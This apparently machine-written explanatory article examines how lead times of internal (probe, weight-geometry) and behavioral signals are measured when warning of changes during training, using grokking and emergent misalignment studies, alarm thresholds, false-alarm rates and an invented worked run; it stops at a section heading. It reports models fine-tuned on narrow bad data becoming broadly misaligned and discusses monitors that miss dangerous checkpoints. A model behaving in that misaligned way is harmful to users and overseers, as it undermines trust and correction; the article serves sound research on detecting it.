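# Comparing how early internal and behavioral signals warn of a change during training

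## What a lead time measures and what it is meant to show

Researchers who study early warnings in neural networks look for measurements that reveal a coming change in behavior while a network is still in training. At each training step, an optimizer adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Over thousands of steps, the network acquires new abilities and habits. Some appear abruptly, and if one of these is harmful, the developer would like to know in time to stop the run, change the data or look more closely.

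Researchers usually measure signals on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular training steps. An internal signal is a number computed from a checkpoint's weights, its gradients (the directions in which training would next push the weights) or its activations (the intermediate values the network produces while processing an input). Many internal signals come from a probe, which here means any fixed readout of the internals, such as a direction in activation space or the activity of one learned feature. A behavioral signal is a number computed from the model's outputs, such as the share of test questions it answers correctly, the share of its replies that a judge marks as harmful, or the probability it gives to a particular answer.

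Several groups have reported that an internal signal moved before behavior did. In an early case, *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found internal "progress measures" that improved before a network's test accuracy suddenly jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that monitoring internals can flag a capability earlier than behavioral evaluation wherever the mechanism forms before the capability shows, but adds that nearly all the evidence so far comes from looking back over finished runs. How much such a result proves depends on what the internal signal preceded.

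### Grokking and emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence comes from two phenomena. The first, grokking, is a delayed jump in test accuracy, long after a network has fitted its training data. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. It soon answered all of those correctly but failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

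Grokking suits early-warning studies because the runs take little compute to repeat and the jump in test accuracy is easy to date. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), for example, dates it to the first step where test accuracy crosses 99%. The usual training curves also appear not to show when the jump is coming. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) points out that a model with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy might be about to generalize or might never do so. It also reports that a measure of curvature in the space of weights began to rise 600 to 1,600 steps before generalization. It is uncertain whether these lead times apply to large models, since Barez and colleagues note that researchers see grokking almost exclusively in closed domains such as arithmetic.

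Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on narrowly harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. To score each model, they sampled its replies to 44 prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had a second model grade them.

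A warning could be useful here because models tend to learn the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) followed fine-tuning runs of 40 steps, with a checkpoint every five. In the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-code task before the broader misalignment appeared. But the onset is much harder to date than in grokking. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the usual single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of prompts, and a low rate can hide a large shift in one kind of behavior. The evidence for internal signals is also contested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the broader misalignment was more brittle than earlier work implied, and that no reproducible internal transition consistently predicted its onset.

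### Events, alarms and lead times

The event is the change in behavior that the signals are meant to warn of, and a stated rule has to give it a date. "The model became misaligned" has no date; "more than 6% of graded replies were misaligned for the first time" has one. An alarm is the first step at which a signal meets its own stated rule for a warning. Two differences follow from these dates:

> lead time = step of the event − step of the alarm
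>
> internal advantage = step of the behavioral alarm − step of the internal alarm

A lead time is positive when the alarm came before the event. The internal advantage is the lead time of the internal signal minus that of the behavioral signal, for the same event in the same run, so it is positive when the internal alarm came first. The date of the event cancels out in this subtraction. If a stricter rule moves the event 1,000 steps later and the alarm rules stay the same, both lead times grow by 1,000 steps and the internal advantage does not change.

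*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions. It measures how far a model's activations drift along seven directions associated with traits such as honesty and power-seeking, and uses a regression to predict the misalignment rate from the drift. The internal alarm went off when the predicted rate passed 6%, and the event was the measured rate passing 6%, with a checkpoint every ten steps. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the event in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps. Reporting that the alarm came at or before the event in 20 of 24 runs would be accurate, but readers could easily conclude that the monitor usually gave advance warning. Nghiem and colleagues see its value as lightweight screening.

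The event in this study is a behavioral metric crossing a threshold, so the lead time is also the internal signal's advantage over that metric at that threshold. In most studies the two numbers differ.

Papers also score late alarms differently. The definition above gives them negative lead times. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, scores an alarm after the event as zero, and *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* computes lead time only over correct alarms. Under Howe's convention, the four late alarms of Nghiem and colleagues would count as zeros, which would raise their mean lead time without any change in the monitor.

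A long lead time can also be uninformative. An alarm that goes off at step 0 of every run has the longest possible lead. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a similar case in a study of six language models at eight checkpoints each. Xun trained probes to read the correct answer to a task from the models' activations and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At step 1,000, the first checkpoint, the probes already scored at least 0.99 in every model, while the largest model's outputs rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over the course of training. The probes did come first, but a score that is near its maximum at the first checkpoint can't be used to predict when the outputs will improve. A lead time therefore needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs without the event in which the signal raises an alarm anyway.

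### Three claims that are easy to run together

A report that an internal signal "gave earlier warning" can mean any of the following:

- The internal alarm precedes the event.
- The internal alarm precedes the alarm of one particular behavioral metric.
- The internal alarm precedes the alarm of any behavioral metric that the researchers could have used.

In a hypothetical fine-tuning run, the event is the point at which harmful replies first exceed 10% of all replies, which happens at step 6,000. A probe raises an alarm at step 5,000. The researchers also track two behavioral signals, the share of harmful replies, with a warning threshold below 10%, and the average probability that the model gives to a fixed set of harmful answers.

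| Signal | Alarm | Lead time | Probe's internal advantage over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 5,000 | +1,000 | |
| Share of harmful replies | 5,800 | +200 | +800 |
| Probability of fixed harmful answers | 4,500 | +1,500 | −500 |

The probe gives warning 1,000 steps before the event, but its advantage over behavioral signals depends on which metric it is compared with. If the researchers had compared it only with the answer probabilities, they would have found an internal advantage of −500 steps, because the probabilities gave warning earlier than the probe. If they had compared it only with the harmful replies, they would have found an advantage of 800 steps, which is correct for that metric but false as a claim about behavioral metrics in general.

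Which claim matters depends on the purpose. To stop a run in time, a developer needs an alarm that precedes the event, whether the signal is internal or behavioral. To decide whether a probe should replace a particular behavioral test, the developer needs to know how much earlier the probe raises an alarm than that test does. The claim that an internal signal precedes any behavioral metric matters for the broader argument that some warnings can be found only by looking inside the model.

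Howe's experiments clearly separate the event being predicted from the rival metric. Howe trained 30 small language models and dated the step at which each became able to continue a repeated sequence by copying from its earlier occurrence. An internal signal, the formation of an attention component that this ability builds on, preceded the event by a median of 975 steps. Training loss is a behavioral signal because it is computed from the probabilities the model gives to text. A rule based on it preceded the same event by a median of 50 steps, roughly 925 fewer than the internal signal. Howe chose the loss rule's threshold with the outcomes already known, which favored that rule, so the comparison is good evidence that the internal signal warns earlier than training loss in these small models. Other output metrics might have done better than training loss, though Howe also found that the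 gradual rise in copying before the jump did not help predict when the jump would come.

The choice of rival can account for nearly all of an apparent head start. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, fine-tuned four language models on conversations meant to make them helpful, harmless or both, and tracked the geometric shape of their activations. The shape changed a great deal early in training. In three of the four models the rate of refusals to harmful prompts hardly moved from 2–3%, so by that metric the internals had changed and behavior had not. The researchers then measured how fast the models' next-word probabilities were changing. In nine runs covering three of the models, the internal change peaked five steps before the change in output probabilities in five runs and at the same checkpoint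 in four. The checkpoints were five steps apart, so the internal lead was never more than one checkpoint. (A peak is not quite an alarm, because nobody can identify it until it has passed.)

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on mixtures with different shares of bad data. A feature they call the "toxic persona" was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose above zero only in mixtures with more bad data, at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This shows only that the feature changed at a lower share of bad data than the score on one particular evaluation, which used 44 prompts and a strict grader. Because each point is a separate finished model, the result gives no lead time in training steps.

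Showing that an internal signal comes before every behavioral metric on a list doesn't establish that it comes before any possible behavioral metric, and a single earlier metric would refute that claim. One argument for the claim needs no experiment. A network computes its output probabilities from the activations of its last layer, so anyone with those activations and the output weights can compute any metric based on those probabilities. The best possible internal readout is therefore never later than the best behavioral one on the same inputs. But the argument doesn't guarantee this for the particular probe a study tests, which discards most of what the activations contain.

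### Why output probabilities count as behavioral here

The second behavioral signal in the invented example uses the probabilities from which the model would sample a reply, rather than a reply itself. These probabilities count as behavioral because they describe what the model is likely to output, and some studies treat them the same way. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports the likelihood of fixed harmful answers under behavioral evaluation, alongside the grading of freely written replies. Xun calls the corresponding measure "behavioral readability".

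Papers about audits often draw the line elsewhere. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts sampling probabilities, like neuron activations, as part of a system's inner workings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes them as limited access to internals. *Diff Mining* (2026) takes a middle position, treating a method that uses output probabilities as one that needs no internals but does need more than generated text. These papers classify data by what a company must give an outsider. That is sensible for audit rules, since someone who can only chat with a model doesn't see its probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the probabilities can expose details of its architecture. A developer monitoring its own training run, however, already has both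 internal and behavioral data.

If output probabilities counted as internal, the −500 in the table would compare two internal signals, and only the +800 would still compare an internal signal with a behavioral one. Still, a shift in probabilities is different from a shift in behavior. Haseeb and Tahir caution that their likelihood measure does not directly estimate how often a model writes misaligned replies. On nine test prompts, their three fine-tuned models wrote misaligned replies 39% to 51% of the time, while the models' average preference between the fixed harmful and harmless answers was close to zero. An event defined by replies can therefore occur at a different training step from one defined by probabilities.

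### The worked run

In a real run nobody knows when the underlying change began, so nobody can say whether a measured head start is correct. An invented run removes that difficulty. It lasts 10,000 steps, and a single hidden quantity, x, drives everything in it:

> x = 0 up to step 4,000
>
> x = (step − 4,000) / 4,000 from step 4,000 to step 8,000
>
> x = 1 from step 8,000 on

At each checkpoint, the internal signal equals x plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The behavioral signal comes from sampled responses, each of which shows the new behavior with probability 0.2x.

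| Step | x | Internal reading, on average | Chance that a response shows the behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5% |
| 6,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 7,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 15% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

Both signals depend only on x and start to change at step 4,000, so a fair comparison should not credit either with an earlier start. But the internal change is easier to detect at step 4,400, when x is 0.1. The internal reading is then on average two standard deviations above its starting level, while only one response in 50 shows the new behavior, so a researcher who samples ten responses will probably not see it. In such a set-up, an internal alarm may well come first, and a developer could make good use of it, but it would not show that the inside of the model changed before its behavior did.

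The definition of lead time does not fix the date of the event. If the event is the point where the new behavior reaches a 5% chance, it happens at step 5,000. With a 10% threshold, it happens at step 6,000, and every alarm gets 1,000 more steps of lead time. The definition also leaves open the alarm thresholds, the number of sampled responses and the spacing of checkpoints. Later sections change one such choice at a time in this run.

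## Thresholds, baselines and equal false-alarm rates

An alarm rule turns a series of noisy readings into a single alarm time. Different rules give different alarm times for the same readings, so the size of a reported lead depends on both the network and the rules. If the rule for the internal signal is more sensitive than the rule for the behavioral signal, the internal alarm will tend to come first whatever happens in the network.

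### The parts of an alarm rule

Most rules start from a baseline window, a stretch of early training that shows the signal's normal level. The threshold is either a multiple of that level, such as ten times the baseline, or a number of standard deviations above it. Some rules add a floor, an absolute value that the signal must also exceed. A floor matters when the baseline is close to zero, because a multiple of the baseline is then also close to zero. The internal signal in the worked run has an average baseline of exactly zero, so "ten times the baseline" would be useless there. Under a persistence requirement, the signal must stay above the threshold for several readings in a row, so that one stray reading doesn't count as a warning.

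A reader can't judge from the threshold alone how often a rule will give false alarms. In a negative version of the worked run, x stays at 0 for all 10,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Each internal reading has about a one in 740 chance of exceeding 0.15, which is three standard deviations. Over 100 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 13%. With a threshold of two standard deviations, it is 90%. But a rule that requires two consecutive readings above two standard deviations gives a false alarm in only 5% of such runs. In the worked run itself, where the change does happen, this rule and the rule that requires a single reading above three standard deviations both typically raise the alarm at step 4,600.

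A baseline taken from two or three readings is noisy, while a long baseline window may include the beginning of the change, which raises the baseline and delays the alarm. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) discuss the same problem in ecology, where researchers look for signs that a lake or a fishery is about to collapse. They note that window sizes vary across studies in that field and that the choice can affect the result.

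### Onset, midpoint, peak and completion

A change that takes thousands of steps can be dated in several ways. Onset is when a signal first leaves its baseline, the midpoint is when it has covered half the distance to its final value, and completion is when it gets close to that value. Some signals, such as a measure of how fast the network is changing, rise and then fall again, so researchers date them by their peak. If the change follows an S-shaped curve, its speed peaks at the midpoint, so a date based on peak speed comes before one based on completion, even though both signals began to move at the same time.

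In the worked run, the same two signals can give a positive or negative internal advantage. This table shows the steps at which the average readings cross the thresholds, ignoring noise.

| Internal alarm | Behavioral alarm | Internal step | Behavioral step | Internal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.15 | Above 6% | 4,600 | 5,200 | +600 |
| Half of final value | Half of final value | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
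| Above 0.15 | Above 1% | 4,600 | 4,200 | −400 |
| Above 0.15 | 98% of final value | 4,600 | 7,920 | +3,320 |

Both signals are proportional to x, so the order of the alarms depends only on what fraction of its final value each signal must reach to cross its threshold. An internal threshold of 0.15 is 15% of that signal's final value. The behavioral rate ends at 20%, so a behavioral threshold of 6% is 30% of its final value, and the behavioral alarm comes after twice as much change as the internal one. If the behavioral threshold is 1%, or 5% of the final value, the behavioral alarm comes first.

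The last row compares the onset of the internal signal with the completion of the behavioral one, which gives a lead of 3,320 steps even though both signals started to change at the same time. Someone watching the internal signal would have had that many steps before the behavioral change was nearly complete, but someone watching for the onset of the behavioral signal would have had about as long.

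Using the same fraction of the final value for both signals removes this effect, but the final value isn't known until training ends. The method can therefore help determine which signal changed first, but it can't serve as a warning rule. Nghiem and colleagues avoided the problem by using one scale and one threshold for both the alarm and the event, and found a median lead of zero.

### An onset compared with a completed change

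Some of the longest reported leads in grokking come from a measure called the commutator defect. Xu (a different author from Xun) measured it in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026). *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, by the same author, extended the work to SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and Dyck, where a network trained on only 50 strings tracks how deeply the parentheses in a string are nested.

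The defect measures how much the order of two training updates matters. Starting from the current weights, the researcher takes a gradient step on one small batch of data, A, and then another on a second batch, B. The researcher then goes back to the same weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the sizes of the two steps:

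> defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖)

Here θ_AB and θ_BA are the two sets of final weights, η is the step size, and g_A and g_B are the gradients on the two batches. If the loss surface is flat nearby, the order of the batches makes no difference and the defect is zero. A large defect is a sign of curvature. For SCAN and Dyck, Xu took the median of five such measurements every 100 to 500 training steps.

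The alarm, which the paper calls the defect onset, is the first step at which the median defect exceeds both ten times its baseline and a floor of 20. The baseline is the median of the first three measurements. The event is the first step at which test accuracy exceeds 98% for three consecutive evaluations. Of 13 SCAN runs, 12 met that criterion, and 11 of those had a detectable onset, always before the event. Of 16 Dyck runs, 15 met it. According to the paper's text, 14 of these had an onset before the event, but the per-run table lists 15.

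These rules compare the beginning of one change with the end of another, like the last row of the worked-run table. Only the event has to persist to count, which can lengthen the lead further. At the highest learning rate (the setting for how large each weight update is), test accuracy in the Dyck runs crossed the 98% line 80 to 87 times. In one of these runs, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, the same step as the defect onset. The event is dated to step 11,900 because that is when accuracy first stayed above the line for three evaluations. The reported lead is 11,000 steps, but a rule that used the first crossing would give a lead of zero. The stricter rule is a sensible way to date lasting generalization but a poor way to establish which signal moved first.

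For six runs, the paper also gives the first step at which test accuracy reached 95%. The onset dates are the same, so the difference in lead comes entirely from how the event is defined.

| Run (seed) | Defect onset | Accuracy reaches 95% | Accuracy stays above 98% | Lead to 95% | Lead to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck (42) | 200 | 600 | 2,900 | 400 | 2,700 |
| Dyck (137) | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
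| Dyck (2024) | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 | 800 | 7,300 |
| SCAN (42) | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| SCAN (137) | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| SCAN (2024) | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

The average lead falls from 4,733 to 800 steps in Dyck and from 5,767 to 2,033 in SCAN. Even 95% is close to completion. The natural comparison for the defect's onset would be the step at which test accuracy first left its floor, but the paper's tables don't include it. The paper gives a rough idea of that step while describing another measurement, where it places the onset of generalization at about step 600 in Dyck and about step 1,500 in SCAN. By that comparison, the defect would lead by around 400 steps in the three Dyck runs. In SCAN, it would lead by about 800 and 500 steps in two runs and trail by about 200 in the third. These are approximate figures for six runs, but they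 suggest that most of the published lead is the time accuracy took to climb, and that the defect's lead over the start of that climb is much smaller.

### Why the lead grows with the length of the run

The paper's most striking claim is about how the lead grows. Across learning rates, it fits a power law in which the lead time is proportional to the event step raised to an exponent α. The reported exponents are all above 1:

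| Task | Exponent α | R² | Runs in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 1.27 | 0.97 | 43 |
| SCAN | 1.18 | 0.990 | 11 |
| Dyck | 1.13 | 0.908 | 14 |

(R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line accounts for.) An exponent above 1 means the warning time grows proportionally faster than the length of the run, and the paper concludes that the signal is most useful where training is slowest. In the slowest SCAN run, the onset came at step 3,000 and the event at step 115,000, which the paper describes as a 97.4% advance warning window.

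But lead time is the event step minus the onset step, so the event step appears on both sides of the fit. Suppose that the onset always comes at the same step c, regardless of when the network will generalize. The lead is then t − c, where t is the event step, and the slope of the lead against t on logarithmic axes is

> slope = t / (t − c)

This is greater than 1 for any positive c. It equals 2 when the event comes at twice c, 1.11 at ten times c, and 1.01 at a hundred times c. An alarm set to go off at step 1,000 of every run therefore has a lead that grows proportionally faster than the event step, even though it uses no information about the network. The share of the run after the alarm is 1 − c/t, which approaches 100% as runs get longer.

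In the 11 SCAN runs, the events range from step 1,700 to step 115,000, a factor of 68, while the onsets range only from step 700 to step 3,000, a factor of about four. If we replace every onset in the table with step 1,000 and leave the event steps unchanged, the same kind of fit gives an exponent of 1.21 with an R² of 0.985. Using step 700 instead gives an exponent of 1.13, so the published value of 1.18 lies between the two. Since a fixed onset step does about as well as the measured onsets, the fit is not evidence that the defect contains information about when a network will generalize.

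A better test compares the onset steps with the event steps. In the SCAN runs, an event that comes ten times as late goes with an onset about twice as late. Much of that could be the effect of the learning rate, which can delay both. Among runs with the same learning rate, the relation is weak. Two SCAN runs had onsets at step 1,500, but one generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. From the alarm alone, no one could have told whether generalization was 2,500 or 14,500 steps away.

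The Dyck onsets are more scattered, from step 200 to step 13,500, so a single fixed step describes them less well. They also don't correspond closely to when the runs generalized. At one learning rate, the run with the earliest onset (step 1,000) generalized last, at step 44,000, and the run with the latest onset (step 13,500) generalized first, at step 29,000. At another learning rate, where the defect was measured every 100 steps, all three onsets came at step 200. That puts the alarm among the first three measurements, which set the baseline.

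The alarm also doesn't reliably separate the runs that will generalize from those that won't. In the modular arithmetic experiments, two of the six operations never generalized, yet their defects rose to between 30 and 50 times the baseline, well past the alarm threshold of ten times. The other four reached at least 513 times the baseline. A threshold of 100 would separate the two groups, but Xu warns that the gap is visible only afterwards, because the early curves overlap. Xu doesn't report how much warning that threshold would give. He describes the defect onset as necessary but not sufficient for grokking.

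The later paper reports "0 false positives" in six control runs without weight decay (a pressure toward smaller weights that helps networks generalize). It counted the control runs that generalized, and none did. A false-alarm rate would instead be the share of those six runs in which the defect passed its threshold.

In Xu's separate intervention experiments, restricting the updates to a few directions in weight space delayed or prevented generalization in all three tasks. So the geometry that the defect measures may well matter for grokking, even if the defect is a poor predictor of when grokking happens.

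### One detector at three thresholds

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* reports lead times together with false alarms, so readers can see the trade-off between them. The researchers trained small transformers on modular addition and, every two steps, recorded the network's log-probability for the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples. They summarized each set of 100 values by its quantiles and fitted a simple linear model to how the quantiles moved over a 500-step window. The signal is the fitting error, or residual, which is large when the network's outputs change in a way that the linear model doesn't fit.

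This signal comes from output probabilities, so it counts as behavioral under the definitions used here. Test accuracy gives almost no warning of grokking, but a richer summary of the outputs may give some, even one computed on training examples that the network already answers correctly.

The main rule raises an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline for two consecutive windows. The researchers tested it on 17 runs with new random seeds, of which five grokked and 12 did not, and compared it with two rules that need only one window. They left out runs with strong weight decay, which generalized early.

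| Rule | Grokking runs with an alarm before the event | Other runs with a false alarm | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 (100%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 (80%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 of 12 (25%) | not reported |

The rule with the longest lead, 1,774 steps, missed no events but gave a false alarm in almost every run. Reporting only its lead and its lack of missed events would be accurate but would hide that the detector is nearly useless. The middle rule is better, but the sample is small, so the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 21% to 79%, and the interval for its median lead runs from 142 to 2,426 steps. Its median lead of 1,068 steps also leaves out grokking runs in which the alarm came too late. Including those runs reduces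 the median to 574 steps.

On another set of 16 runs, with seeds the researchers had used before, the same rule gave no correct alarms and no false ones, although five of the runs grokked. A threshold of ten times the baseline was too strict for these seeds but loose for the other set, so the paper treats the threshold as a heuristic and doesn't claim to have calibrated it.

A shared multiple is an equally poor way to compare different signals. The researchers applied the main rule to several signals from four grokking runs. Log-probabilities produced alarms in all four runs, two of them before the event. Logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities, produced alarms in three, all of them late. Hidden activations produced none. The researchers warn against concluding that hidden activations are a worse signal, since the method works best on single numbers and the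 activations had about 1,900 dimensions. The paper also gives no separate false-alarm rates for these signals, so the rule may have been much stricter for some than for others.

### Giving both signals the same false-alarm rate

Statisticians have long studied this problem as sequential change detection. Observations arrive one at a time, their distribution changes at an unknown moment, and the aim is to detect the change as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and illustrates the trade-off with a signal whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, while its standard deviation stays at 1. The shift is too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, a detector flags it 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would catch the shift much sooner, but it raises a false alarm at observation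 112.

Their detector, CUSUM, adds up evidence over time. For each observation, it computes the logarithm of how much more likely that value is after the change than before it, adds this to a running total, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. It raises an alarm when the total reaches the threshold. A simpler rule, the Shewhart chart, uses only the latest observation or batch, as the three-standard-deviation rule in the worked run does. CUSUM is much better at finding small, lasting changes because it also uses earlier readings, so a comparison that used CUSUM for one signal and a Shewhart chart for the other would favor the first signal for reasons unrelated to the network.

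The field compares detectors by fixing a limit on false alarms and then asking which has the shortest delay. When the limit, α, is small, the best achievable delay is approximately

> delay ≈ |log α| / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the signal's distribution is after the change from what it was before. A signal with twice the divergence needs about half as many observations at the same limit. The formula assumes an abrupt change and independent observations, and training signals usually drift gradually, so it is no more than a guide. It does show that a delay has no meaning without its α. The definitions of a false-alarm rate also differ. For Xie and colleagues it is a rate per observation, the inverse of the average wait until a false alarm, whereas here it is the share of negative runs with at least one. The longer a run and the more checkpoints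 it has, the higher the second figure will be for the same rule.

A version of the worked run shows how much two seemingly equal rules can differ. Suppose that the researchers grade 100 responses at each checkpoint, that checkpoints are 100 steps apart, and that the grader wrongly flags 1% of ordinary responses. They set both alarms at three standard deviations above the baseline, which for the behavioral signal means four or more flagged responses. The false-alarm rates in this table are for 10,000-step negative runs, and the alarm steps are medians over runs with no alarm before the change begins at step 4,000.

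| Rule | Internal false alarms | Behavioral false alarms | Internal alarm | Behavioral alarm | Internal advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at three standard deviations | 13% | 84% | 4,600 | 4,400 | −200 |
| Both at a false-alarm rate of about 5% | 5% | 5% | 4,600 | 4,700 | +100 |
| Both at a false-alarm rate of about 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4,700 | 4,900 | +200 |

When both thresholds are set at the same number of standard deviations, the behavioral alarm seems to come first, but it would go off in 84% of the runs in which nothing happens. This rate is so high because small counts have a skewed distribution. When the average is one flagged response in 100, four or more occur by chance much more often than they would under a normal distribution. When both rules have the same false-alarm rate, the internal alarm comes first by one or two checkpoints. This is an advantage in detection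 only, and it depends on using 100 responses per checkpoint.

The size of the advantage changes with the chosen rate, so Boettiger and Hastings recommend comparing indicators across the whole range with a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. To draw one, a researcher moves the threshold from strict to loose and plots the share of true events detected against the share of false alarms. Ecologists can't rerun history, so Boettiger and Hastings fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching collapse, then simulated 500 series from each. They measured how often two indicators could distinguish the two sets of series. One was rising variance, a popular indicator, and the other was based on which of the two models fits the data better.

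| Data | Detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Detected at 5% false alarms: model fit | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: model fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice-core record of a glaciation | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance detected about 5% of the collapses at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is no better than chance. Boettiger and Hastings explain that it had seemed promising because researchers had mostly tested such indicators on systems they already knew to be heading for a transition, where false alarms could not occur. Comparing indicators at only one rate can also mislead. In the simulated population, the model-based indicator detected clearly more collapses at a 5% false-alarm rate, but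 rising variance gave slightly fewer false alarms when each indicator was set to detect 90% of collapses.

An ROC curve shows whether an alarm came but not when. To compare lead times, researchers can use the same procedure and also record the step of each alarm. For each of several false-alarm rates, they would set both signals' thresholds on runs where the event never happens, then compare the two alarm steps within each run where it does. Runs in which a signal gives no alarm before the event have to stay in the comparison, because otherwise a strict rule can seem to warn early when it catches only the easy cases.

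The false-alarm rate also depends on whether alarms are counted by checkpoint or by run. Nghiem and colleagues score each checkpoint separately, and their monitor wrongly flagged five of 251 safe checkpoints, a rate of 2.0%. All five belonged to runs that later became dangerous. Counted by run, they are early warnings, and none of the 12 runs that stayed safe had an alarm. Four monitors of internal signals happened to have the same 2.0% rate, so their miss rates can be compared fairly. The monitor using seven trait directions missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, the two using directions derived from the data missed 18.0% and 19.8%, and the one using only the overall size of the drift missed 24.0%. A monitor using a single "evil persona" direction missed 3.7%, but it wrongly flagged 25.5% of the safe checkpoints, so its low miss rate can't be compared directly with the others.

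Few studies report results this way yet. Howe notes that an earlier study of spectral warning indicators in four settings did not report lead times or false-alarm rates, or compare the indicators with simpler signals. Howe's own similar indicator, which needed no labels, failed when retested on new runs.

### When a strict threshold hides an advantage

Unequal false-alarm rates can also hide an internal signal's advantage. In the worked run with 100 graded responses, a cautious researcher might wait until the internal reading passes 0.5, which is ten standard deviations above its baseline. This makes a false alarm practically impossible, but it delays the alarm until step 6,000. A behavioral rule with a 5% false-alarm rate gives its alarm at step 4,700, so the researcher would report an internal advantage of −1,300 steps. At equal false-alarm rates, the internal alarm comes 100 steps before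 the behavioral one.

Thresholds can accidentally become too strict when researchers carry them over to a new setting. Nghiem and colleagues set theirs on models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They then applied the same monitors to models in which training had changed all the weights. The signal still ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones most of the time, with a score of 0.92 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. But at the old threshold, the monitors missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints while wrongly flagging no more than 2.6% of the safe ones. With a larger model, Qwen 14B, one of the monitors missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers refitted it on that model's own runs, after which it missed 16.4%.

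Two signals with equal false-alarm rates on one group of runs may have different rates on the next. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* compares its output-based residual, a behavioral signal, with an internal one, the total size of the network's weights. The researchers chose a threshold for each signal that aimed at a 50% false-alarm rate on the runs with reused seeds, then tested both on nine new runs, four of which grokked. The residual gave a correct alarm in three of those four, with a median lead of 273.5 steps. The size of the weights gave no alarm in any of the nine. The residual appears to have done better, but the weight signal's false-alarm rate on the new runs was zero, not the intended 50%.

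The internal signal, the size of the weights, raised no alarms on the new runs, so its false-alarm rate was zero instead of the intended 50%. Its threshold was too strict, but the signal was still informative. When the researchers ranked 22 runs by the highest value each signal reached, the size of the weights separated the grokking runs from the others almost perfectly, with a score of 0.98, while the residual scored 0.41, slightly worse than guessing. That ranking uses whole runs, including what happened after the event, so it doesn't show that the size of the weights would have given an early alarm at a looser threshold. The researchers acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a new calibration for each signal. Without one, the result doesn't show which of the two warns earlier.

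## Sample budgets and the power to see a rare behavior

Two alarms with the same false-alarm rate can still need different amounts of change to go off. The amount depends on how precise each measurement is, and so on how much effort the researchers put into it. A study that averages a probe over 100 prompts but samples only 20 replies has measured the model's internals more precisely than its behavior, and the internal signal may seem to warn earlier for that reason alone.

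### Averages and counts

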